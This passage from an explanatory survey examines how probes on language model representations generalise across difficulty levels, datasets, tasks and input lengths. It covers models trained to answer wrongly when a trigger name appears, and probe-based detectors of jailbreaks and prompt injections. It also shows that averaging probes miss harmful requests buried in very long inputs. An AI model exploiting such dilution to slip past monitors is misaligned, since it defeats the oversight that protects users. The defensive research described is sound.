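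*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which concerns the training of models in general, criticises earlier work for dividing data only coarsely into easy and hard. It estimates difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with the probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

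so a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. Fitting the formula to the answers of many models gives each question its own difficulty, and a researcher can then train on one level and test on several others. For probing, this would reduce the circularity of sample loss, provided the probe under test is not among the models that supply the answers. It would not make the score any easier to interpret, since a difficulty of 1.5 says nothing about what makes a question hard.

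Splitting by hardness can also change the data in unintended ways. *CellARC* (2025), a reasoning benchmark based on cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to fixed rules), has separate interpolation and extrapolation test sets of 1,000 problems each. It selects the extrapolation problems by three measures, including how well the worked examples cover the question. The selection also changed the mix of rule families, and the paper cautions that the extrapolation scores mainly reflect performance on two of those families. The arc-length experiment had the same difficulty with its missing labels.

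The idea behind the hard-set control run also appears in tests on new datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post about probes on 18 datasets, compares each transferred probe with probes trained on the target dataset and calls the result "recovered accuracy". If probes trained on a dataset reach only 70% on it, a transferred probe that scores 68% has lost little, even if it scored 95% on its original data.

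## Extrapolating to larger numbers and harder problems

Researchers must decide where to separate easy grammatical examples from hard ones. Numbers have a natural boundary at the edge of the training range, so testing a probe on 501 requires extrapolation if it was trained on values up to 500. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested probes on numbers inside and outside the training range. Researchers can also order questions, though more roughly, by school grade or number of reasoning steps.

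### Three tasks within a range

Wallace and colleagues took vectors for number strings such as "71" and trained probes on three tasks:

- **List maximum:** given the vectors of five numbers of similar size, pick the largest.
- **Decoding:** given one number's vector, predict its value.
- **Addition:** given two vectors, predict the sum.

They used linear regression and a three-layer network for decoding, and only the three-layer network for addition. For list maximum, they used a small recurrent network that reads the five vectors in order. In the interpolation test, they trained on a random 80% of the integers in a range, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results over five shuffles. The table gives results for 0 to 999, and its decoding results come from the three-layer network. Errors are root-mean-square. GloVe is a system similar to word2vec, and the character networks read a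 number digit by digit.

| Source of the vectors | List maximum: accuracy | Decoding: error | Addition: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 23% | 292.9 | 410.3 |
| word2vec | 78% | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| GloVe | 78% | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| BERT | 62% | 29.0 | 67.8 |
| ELMo | 88% | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Untrained character network | 87% | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Character network trained with the probe | 93% | 4.9 | 7.8 |

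Always guessing the middle of the range would give a decoding error of about 289. Random vectors do no better than that, while all the others do far better. Wallace and colleagues conclude that pre-trained vectors capture the size of numbers. But a character network with random weights decodes numbers better than any of the pre-trained sources. The digits of "473" give its value, so a probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about size. This explanation doesn't apply to word2vec and GloVe, which treat each number as a single word.

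### Fitting a curve without a number line

The interpolation test is easier than it looks. If a random 20% of the integers are missing from training, both neighbours of a test number are missing only about 4% of the time. A rule that returned the value of the nearest training number would have an error of about 1.1, lower than any in the table. This rule only requires numbers of similar size to have similar vectors.

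Suppose a representation has eleven features, one for each of the landmarks −500, −400, and so on up to 500. Each feature is 1 at its landmark and falls linearly to 0 at the landmarks on either side. A linear probe can use the landmark values as its weights. For 350, the features for 300 and 400 are both 0.5, so the probe returns 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 400 = 350. For 700, every feature is 0, so the probe returns 0. The table compares this representation with one that contains the value itself and one whose outermost features stay at 1 beyond their landmarks.

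| What the representation contains | 350 | 480 | 700 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 350 | 480 | 700 | 2000 |
| Landmarks | 350 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Landmarks, outermost features stay at 1 | 350 | 480 | 500 | 500 |

All three probes are perfect from −500 to 500, so no interpolation test can distinguish them. Only the first has found a number line that continues past the training data. A high R² doesn't show that a probe has found such a line, just as it didn't settle the question for the coordinates of towns. Linear regression on BERT's vectors had a decoding error of 64 for 0 to 999, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.95.

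### Outside the range

To test extrapolation, Wallace and colleagues trained decoding probes on 80% of the integers from −500 to 500 and tested them on held-out numbers from −2000 to 2000. The probes failed outside the training range with all six kinds of vectors shown. With BERT, the predictions usually stayed near the highest training value, as in the last row of the example, while with word2vec they fell almost steadily as the numbers grew. Probes trained on addition also failed to extrapolate.

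Poor extrapolation may be caused by the probe rather than the representation. Wallace and colleagues also trained probes on the number's logarithm alone. In the interpolation test for 0 to 9999, these probes found the maximum only 68% of the time and had a decoding error of 276, compared with 76% and 62 for probes on ELMo's vectors. The logarithm determines the number's value, so the poor result must come from the probe or its training. The same control would be useful outside the training range. If a probe fails there even when given the number itself, its failure on a network's vectors is not evidence that the network lacks a number line.

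List maximum requires only the order of the numbers. Here the training numbers ran from 0 to 150, and random guessing gives 20%.

| Source of the vectors | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 14% | 16% | 11% |
| GloVe | 19% | 17% | 21% |
| BERT | 35% | 11% | 14% |
| ELMo | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| Untrained character network | 80% | 47% | 41% |
| Character network trained with the probe | 81% | 75% | 73% |

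Wallace and colleagues describe these accuracies as closer to the interpolation results than the decoding and addition results are. This is true of the character networks and partly of ELMo, which also reads characters, but word2vec and GloVe are at chance. ELMo's remaining accuracy may not come from its training, because the untrained character network beats it in two of the three ranges.

Shared digits may explain the pattern. To compare 167 with 172, a probe can compare the 6 with the 7, as it did for 67 and 72 in training. Every digit in the test numbers except the 2 in 200 appears in the same place in some training number, so the test is close to interpolation for a network that takes digits as input. Word2vec, by contrast, has separate vectors for "167" and "67", with no shared parts.

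Wallace and colleagues began these experiments because a question-answering model had trouble with large numbers. Its score on questions about the longest, shortest or largest item in a passage fell from 67.7 to 32.0 when they multiplied the passage's numbers by 11 to 100. To fix this, they added copies of the training passages with the numbers multiplied by up to 10 and then increased by up to 20. This doubled the score on test passages whose numbers were multiplied by 11 to 20 and increased by 21 to 40.

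The test uses larger factors than training, but many of the resulting numbers still fall within the training range. An original 50 can become 520 in training, while a 10 becomes at most 240 in the test. The extra data therefore turn much of the extrapolation into interpolation. Adding such data is a sensible way to improve a model, but a researcher who does the same with a probe needs to test it on a new, higher range to find out whether its rule extends beyond the training data.

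### Numbers in recent embedding models

More recent models still have trouble with numbers in a different kind of test. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text-embedding models, which turn whole sentences into vectors for uses such as search. It checked, for example, whether the vector for "Who owns over 15% of the company?" was closer to the vector for an answer with a 20% stake than to one with a 5% stake. Accuracy averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models scored 56%, and older kinds scored 51%.

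Accuracy fell from 55.9% for single-digit integers to 50.0% for four-digit ones. Size cannot be the only reason, since accuracy was only 51.5% for numbers with one decimal place, such as 8.3. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models perform poorly on long, precise numbers in general.

This does not test extrapolation, because no probe was trained. A probe might be able to decode a number from a vector even if the number affects the distance between sentences too little to change which answer is closer. The low accuracies are a problem for anyone searching financial documents, but they do not contradict the good interpolation results of 2019.

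### From easy questions to hard ones

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* uses seven hardness scores on four collections of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is the loss of weaker language models trained on increasing amounts of data, a measure related to code length. The seven scores correlate only weakly, so a question that is hard by one score may be easy by another.

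The study sets some boundaries by hand. For science questions, grades 3 to 5 are easy and grade 8 is hard, and for mathematics word problems, two or three steps are easy and six or more are hard. For the two length scores and the loss, the boundaries are the 30th and 70th percentiles. It then measures accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or none:

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

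The "hard" condition serves the same purpose as the hard-set control run, but its training data contain only hard examples.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human scores. These figures come from putting eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, not from probes, although the paper reports that the finding also holds for linear probes. The model processes the question together with one possible answer, and the probe computes a number from the representation of the last token. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest number. Each probe was trained on only 160 questions so that enough hard ones remained for testing.

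The study also used linear probes to compare whether easy or hard data are more worth collecting. If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, easy data more often than not gave better results on hard questions for the same budget. On high-school and college science questions, easy data were also better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Larger differences in difficulty reduced the benefit. For college questions, the share recovered by the prompting method fell from 74% with grade 8 examples to 57% with grade 3 examples. The paper's experiments don't rule out that Llama 2 had seen some of the test questions during training, in which case a "hard" question might require only recall.

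### Probes for models trained to give wrong answers

In the previous study, a probe for correct answers could succeed by predicting the model's output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* separates the correct answer from the output by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". For sums, the error is to increase the first digit of the correct result by one. The study uses 96 such models, trained from eight base models and 12 datasets.

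The easy and hard sets are the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. For addition, hardness is the size of the smaller number. Questions about cities count as harder when the city has a smaller population. For some language tasks, the study measured hardness by how well other language models performed.

In the main test, the study trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested how well they recognised correct answers to Bob's hard ones. It used seven linear probe designs, some of which took a contrast pair as input, meaning the same question followed by each of its two possible answers. The share recovered compares a probe's AUROC with those of two reference probes, one trained on Bob's wrong labels (0.53 on average) and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts (0.87).

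| Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Difference between the mean vectors of true and false examples | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis, which also uses the spread of the vectors | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search, which looks for opposite predictions on each pair | 54% |
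| Main direction of the differences within pairs | 54% |

The last two designs need labels only to decide which end of their scale means "true". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, so it mostly followed the truth on hard questions, even where the model had learned to answer wrongly.

The study chose the earliest layer whose AUROC margin over 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's, using validation data similar to the training data and no hard examples. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, this rule would select the earliest layer with at least 0.88. Probes on middle layers generalised better than probes on late layers, which sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

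The hard examples in the addition dataset contain larger numbers, which connects this work to the number experiments. On this dataset, logistic regression recovered 74% of the gap and the difference in means recovered 87%. These probes only had to classify sums as correct or incorrect. They can do this without a number line if the model has already computed whether the sum is correct and represents the result the same way for small and large numbers.

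Shares can also mislead when the two reference scores are close. For questions about capitals, those scores were 0.89 and 0.93, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would have a share of −100% despite ranking the answers well. The formula in the easy-to-hard study has the same weakness.

### Is it easier to go from hard to easy?

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether a probe trained on hard examples can cope with easy ones. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes to predict whether a program written by a language model would pass its tests. The probes were sets of decision trees that read the representations of one or two tokens. They do worse on BigCodeBench, which requires many software libraries, than on LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained algorithmic problems. Klassert also made a version of BigCodeBench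 whose prompts include examples and follow LiveCodeBench's format.

The table below shows AUROCs averaged over the four language models. The last column shows how much of the margin over 0.5 remains after the transfer.

| Training data → test data | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the test benchmark | Drop | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 71% |
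| BigCodeBench with examples → LiveCodeBench | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench with examples | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 83% |

Klassert considers the transfer from complex to easier data strong evidence that the probes detect something general about correctness. Raw scores are higher in that direction, but they are higher on LiveCodeBench whatever the training data. Scores drop less in the transfer from easy to hard, and neither direction consistently keeps more of the margin. The prompt format matters about as much as the direction, even though the underlying problems stay the same.

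Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report the opposite for probes that rate solutions to mathematics problems. Their probes transferred worse from MATH, the harder collection, to GSM8K, the easier one, than in the other direction. The probes were trained to predict the scores from 1 to 5 that DeepSeek-V3 gave for five aspects of each solution, using the representations of a much smaller model.

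The metric is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes and weighted by class size. The table gives F1 in percent for a simpler version of the task, in which scores of 4 and 5 count as high and the rest as low.

| Aspect | Hard to easy (MATH → GSM8K) | Easy to hard (GSM8K → MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | 35.8 | 61.0 |
| Logicality | 27.2 | 62.9 |
| Informativeness | 60.4 | 45.0 |
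| Fluency | 41.6 | 23.6 |
| Factuality | 36.7 | 62.2 |

The claimed direction holds for only three of the five aspects, and for the same three in the version with five scores. Most of the probes also do no better than random guessing. The five scores are equally common in the data, so 40% of the solutions count as high, and a coin flip would get an F1 of about 50%. Only four of the ten high/low results are better than that. With five scores, random guessing would get about 20%, and eight of the ten results are worse. Li and colleagues call the high/low results comparable to those without a change of dataset, but the latter range from 72% to 93% for the same small model.

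#### What the metric hides

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on a threshold. Suppose a probe trained on hard problems gives two good solutions to easy problems scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and three poor ones 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. It ranks them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5 it labels all five as good, and its weighted F1 is only 23%.

This alone could produce a difference between the two directions of transfer. If a probe trained on hard problems generally gives higher scores to solutions to easy ones, it will label too many of them as high. A probe trained on easy problems would then label too many solutions to hard problems as low. Because 60% of the solutions are low, labeling every solution "low" gets an F1 of 45%, while labeling every solution "high" gets 23%. Transfer from hard to easy would therefore score worse even if both probes ranked solutions equally well.

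The explanation is incomplete, since three of the easy-to-hard results are above 60%. The fluency probe's result is also evidence against it, because the probe would score the same 23.6% on MATH if it labelled every solution as high. Reporting AUROC for the same probes would show how much of the difference comes from the threshold.

#### What else differs

The labels also differ. Passing all the tests means the same thing for easy and hard programs, apart from gaps in the tests, but a judge's score of 3 may mean different things for a simple word problem and a long proof. If so, even a probe that had learned the judge's standard on one collection would seem to fail on the other. Some test sets are also tiny. The one for fluency on GSM8K has 17 solutions, so each accounts for about six percentage points of accuracy.

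Neither study varies only difficulty. Klassert's benchmarks require different programming skills, and GSM8K and MATH differ in the kind of mathematics as well as its level. LiveCodeBench problems are labelled by difficulty, with 322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard, so a cleaner test would use only that benchmark. A researcher could train one probe on easy problems and another on the same number of hard ones, test both on new easy and hard problems, and compare their AUROCs at each level.

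## Testing on new datasets and domains

BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench differ in more than difficulty, as do most training sets and the new data a probe is applied to. Researchers therefore also test probes on new topics, sources and tasks, whether or not the new examples are harder. The table lists the common designs, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Shortcut it can expose |
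|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | Task, source, labelling method | Subject matter | Topic words that go with a label |
| New dataset for the same task | Task | Source, style, often the labelling method | Wording or format typical of one dataset |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Task, most of the training data | The test dataset, each one in turn | Recognising a dataset and giving its usual label |
| New task | Property, such as correctness | Type of question and answer, usually the domain | Cues tied to one task, such as answer length |
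| Longer inputs | Task, kind of request | Length and surrounding text | A way of combining tokens that works only at the training length |

The order is rough because the training data matters too. A probe trained on 28 datasets may do better on the 29th than a probe trained on only one.

### A new topic or a new dataset

A probe for language proficiency may do well just by recognising the essay topic. A cross-topic test exposes this by holding out all essays on some topics. This only works if each topic has essays at several proficiency levels, because otherwise all essays on a held-out topic have the same label.

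*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* mentions a success of this kind. Chi and colleagues (2026) scored essays with probes and tested them on essay questions that were absent from training. The agreement between predicted and true scores was about 0.67. The measure is the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between predictions and labels) / (the same after pairing them at random)

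The metric is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. All the essays came from similar groups of American students, so the test could not expose cues that depend on the writers or the exam.

A new dataset can also change such cues. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes do not generalise to texts containing negations. A probe for true statements could fail this way if its training data contains only sentences like "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". It can classify these by checking whether the city and the country belong together, but this rule gives the wrong answer for "Lyon is not in Peru".

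### Grammaticality across datasets and languages

Probes for grammaticality have passed several of these tests. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 language models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe is a difference in means. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean vectors of the grammatical and ungrammatical training sentences, it computes

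θ = μ₁ − μ₀

and calls a sentence grammatical if θᵀx > 0. Here x is the vector of the sentence's final punctuation mark, minus the mean vector for that mark.

They trained this probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A probe counted as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five points. The share of datasets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3 14B.

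Li and Kim also trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon, such as agreement between subject and verb, and tested them on others. They tried all 1,600 combinations of training and test data from 40 BLiMP datasets. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 94.4% of them. Excluding combinations whose training and test data covered the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average across the models. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than between phenomena, so the probes also pick up something specific to each one.

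A probe might still succeed by using the probability the model assigns to a sentence, since grammatical sentences are usually more probable. To test this, Li and Kim took their grammatical training sentences from the least probable fifth and their ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. Yet mean accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

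Plausibility also explains little of the probes' accuracy. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost about one point of accuracy on implausible ones. Grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of datasets about other properties, such as truth and plausibility, compared with 55.9% when the training and test datasets both concerned grammar.

Results across languages are more mixed. Li and Kim trained probes on English in the five strongest models and tested them on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Mandarin. In the two Llama models, the English-trained probes did almost as well as probes trained on the test language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, far fewer probes succeeded when trained on English than when trained on the test language.

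A probe can count as successful here with only modest accuracy. In the five strongest models, the successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73. That is good evidence for a shared direction in the representations, but the probes are too inaccurate to check grammar well.

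### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Probes used as detectors have to meet a higher standard. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise malicious prompts, including harmful requests and attempts to override the model's instructions. They combined 29 datasets, for a total of 168,440 prompts, 32.4% of them malicious. On random splits, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.998.

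A probe can score well on these splits by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Of the 29 datasets, 22 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. Judging by the class shares in the paper, a probe that gave every prompt the most common label in its dataset would classify about 93% of prompts correctly.

David and colleagues therefore held out each dataset in turn, trained on the other 28 and tested on the one left out. They compared five probes. One linear probe uses only the last token of the user's message, and another averages the last 16. The other three use the whole message. The MLP averages its scores for all tokens, the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and MultiMax uses the highest token scores.

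| Probe | AUROC, averaged over datasets | AUROC, pooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| MLP | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

The AUROCs cover only the seven datasets that contain both classes. The accuracies cover all 29 datasets and use a fixed threshold of 0.5. Always answering "harmless" would give an accuracy of 67.6%.

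The best average was 0.918, but the linear probe fell from 0.998 to 0.814. The loss is larger when the probe is used as a detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall fell from 97.4% to an average of 38.9% on the seven datasets, even though David and colleagues set a new threshold for each one.

Part of the fall in AUROC comes from a change in which pairs of prompts the score compares. On a random split, many pairs are easy to tell apart, such as a jailbreak and a Python exercise. In a held-out dataset, both prompts come from the same source and may look much more alike. Computing the random-split AUROC separately within each of the seven datasets would show how much of the fall is due to this.

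The results for individual datasets vary widely. The table gives the share of prompts that three of the probes classified correctly.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear, last token | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | Malicious and harmless prompts | 97.5% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| InjecAgent | Attacks through software tools | 100% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| xLAM | Harmless tool use | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
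| APIGen-MT | Harmless conversations with tool use | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The linear probe detects every attack in InjecAgent, but it also flags more than 92% of the harmless prompts in xLAM and nearly all of those in APIGen-MT. Its perfect detection rate on InjecAgent may therefore come from flagging tool use itself rather than from successful transfer. Researchers cannot identify this problem from a dataset with only one class, so they should read its result alongside one from a similar dataset with the other class.

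The random splits did not reveal these failures, since AUROC varied by only about 0.01 percentage points between splits. David and colleagues conclude that the probes learn a mixture of malicious intent and the surface features of particular datasets.

### Pooled and averaged AUROC

The MLP has an average AUROC of 0.844 but a pooled AUROC of 0.747. The average includes only comparisons between prompts in the same dataset, while the pooled value also includes comparisons between malicious prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The invented scores below show how the two can differ.

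| Data | Scores of malicious prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| Dataset B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

The ranking is perfect within each dataset, but the malicious prompts in B score lower than the harmless ones in A, so no single threshold works for both.

Pooling can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, and 90% of the prompts in A and 10% of those in B are malicious. The probe scores every prompt in A higher than every prompt in B, but ranks prompts at random within each dataset. Its average AUROC is 0.5, but its pooled AUROC is 0.90, because you can usually guess a prompt's label from its dataset.

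David and colleagues attribute the MLP's low pooled value to scores that are not comparable across held-out datasets. Retraining may contribute to this, because a different probe scores each held-out dataset. The pooled value therefore combines scores from seven probes, each with its own scale, whereas a deployed detector would use only one probe.

The pooled AUROC and the average across datasets also weight the datasets differently. BIPIA, a dataset of attacks hidden in emails and other material, supplies nearly half of the malicious prompts in the pool. In the average, its 15,000 prompts count no more than the 546 in the smallest dataset. The pooled AUROC is suitable for evaluating a detector that will use one threshold for all its traffic, while the average shows whether a probe can rank prompts within a new source.

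### Language proficiency in new corpora

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* applied the leave-one-out design to nine collections of essays in seven languages. Five kinds of probe predicted the writer's level, from A1 (beginner) to a combined C1 and C2 level, using representations from seven embedding models. A baseline used only text length and average sentence and word length. The values are quadratic weighted kappas.

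| Predictor | Random split | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Margin over the baseline | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The paper gives the probes' drop as 37.9%, but (0.587 − 0.379) / 0.587 is 35.4%. The 0.379 may also be too high. The paper's detailed results for all 35 combinations of model and probe average about 0.36, which would mean a drop of 39% and a margin of only 0.02 over three simple measurements of the text. By either calculation, the probes lose most of their advantage over these measurements.

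The baseline also loses 0.110, about half as much as the probes. One reason may be that essay levels differ greatly between corpora. In one English corpus, 76% of the essays are at B2 or above, while in the Italian corpus only two of 806 are. On a random split, a probe can therefore estimate the level fairly well by recognising the corpus or its language, and the baseline may be able to do the same from essay length. On a held-out corpus, both have to distinguish between essays from the same source.

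It is harder to keep the kappa high on a corpus with few levels. In the Italian corpus, 96% of the essays are at A2 or B1, so even random pairing produces mostly small differences. A one-level error therefore lowers the kappa more than it would in a corpus with the full range of levels.

The held-out corpora are not equally new to the probes. The Italian and German essays come from exams by the same institute, so when the Italian essays are held out, a similar exam remains in the training data. When one of the two Portuguese corpora is held out, the other remains. Holding out whole exam families and whole languages in separate tests would show whether a shared exam family or a shared language matters more.

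The random split also favours the model that scores lower on held-out corpora. Averaged over the five probes at their best layers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats the much smaller E5-Large on the random split, 0.712 to 0.649, but E5-Large leads on held-out corpora, 0.481 to 0.453. Choosing the best layer by its test result somewhat inflates all four scores.

### From one task to another

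Many probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct, so that a user knows when to distrust it. Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 such probes on question answering and summarisation. They gave each probe 1,800 training examples in every setting, so the amount of data could not explain differences between settings.

Their measure is the prediction–rejection ratio. The researcher discards answers one by one, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and tracks the average correctness of the rest. With A for the area under this curve,

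PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

A value of 1 means the probe discards answers in the best possible order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The next table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over three question-answering datasets with short answers. SAPLMA is an MLP probe. HUQ-SATMD combines a probe with the probability the model assigns to its own answer. That probability needs no training, and the last column shows the results of using it alone.

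| Training data | SAPLMA, middle layer | SAPLMA, last layer | HUQ-SATMD | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

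Like a hard-set control run, the first row shows that a probe can do well on these test sets. SAPLMA on the middle layer beats the answer probability in that row but does worse in every other row. HUQ-SATMD still does well when the training data includes many datasets, probably because it uses the answer probability, but it also fails in the harder settings.

SAPLMA did better after training on summaries than after training on the one other question-answering dataset, so a new task is not always the hardest test. That dataset contains medical questions, so it may resemble the test data less than the shared task suggests. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in task, domain, answer length and variety.

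The choice of layer and tokens can affect a probe's performance much more on a new task than on familiar data. Averaged over two models and three datasets, using the middle layer instead of the last raised the PRR from 0.52 to 0.58 on familiar data and from −0.05 to 0.25 on a new task. Averaging the vectors of all answer tokens, instead of using only the last, raised the PRR only from 0.57 to 0.58 on familiar data, but from 0.09 to 0.25 on a new task.

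Small differences between transferred probes need to be checked over repeated runs, because scores can vary with the random seed. In one test on a new task, a last-layer probe scored −0.33 with a single seed but averaged −0.02 over five seeds.

Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers and found that 54% tested only one kind of shift and that no two used the same combination of new datasets. Earlier evaluations tended to use near shifts, such as training on many datasets and testing on one that was left out. Several papers that reported robust probes may therefore have tested them on shifts where a good probe still does fairly well.

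### What counts as a correct answer

The labels for such probes also depend on how researchers decide whether an answer is correct, since answers rarely match the reference word for word. Stacey and colleagues mainly used AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer is factually consistent with the reference, and compared it with judgements by GPT-5. The table gives PRRs for SAPLMA on PubmedQA, a dataset of biomedical questions with long answers.

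| Labels in training | Labels in testing | Same dataset | Left out of the training mix | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The first two rows describe the same probes and the same answers. Leaving PubmedQA out of the training mix removes nearly all of the probe's ability as measured by AlignScore, but does little harm as measured by GPT-5's labels. Which shift is worse also depends on which of the two rules is used.

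Part of the disagreement may come from bare yes-or-no answers, which AlignScore scores low on this dataset but a judge could well accept. In a small check against human preferences, both rules did well on short answers. On summaries, agreement was 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for AlignScore (1 is perfect), with wide margins of error. A poor transfer result for long answers may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the probe.

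Even a perfect rule leaves some randomness. Language models usually sample their answers, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate this randomness from the error of the prediction. If s is the predicted probability of a correct answer, μ the share of correct answers over many attempts, and C the label of a single answer (1 or 0), the expected squared error is

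E[(s − C)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The last term does not depend on the probe. A perfect probe has an error of 0.0475 on questions that the model answers correctly 95% of the time, and 0.25 on questions that the model answers correctly half the time. Moving from the first dataset to the second would multiply the error by about five, even though the probe is perfect on both.

The remedy is to sample several answers to each question, then train and test the probe on μ. On a set of mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues used a linear probe trained this way to predict whether Olmo 3 7B would solve each problem within 16 attempts. The probe's mean squared error was 0.022, compared with 0.066 for predictions based on the true label of one answer.

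### Longer inputs

A probe can also fail when the task stays the same but the inputs get longer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested them on very long ones, made by inserting requests into collections of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

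| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, long inputs added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

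The linear probe fails because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose it gives each token of a harmful request a score of 3 and every other token −1, and raises an alarm if the mean is above zero. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind has a mean of 1. If 900,000 tokens of code surround the same request, the mean is almost −1 and the probe raises no alarm, although it still scores the request's tokens correctly. Attention probes have a similar problem because many ordinary tokens, each with a small weight, can together outweigh the request.

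Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but creates false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, an input of 1,000 tokens triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time. With 900,000 tokens, the rate is 59%.

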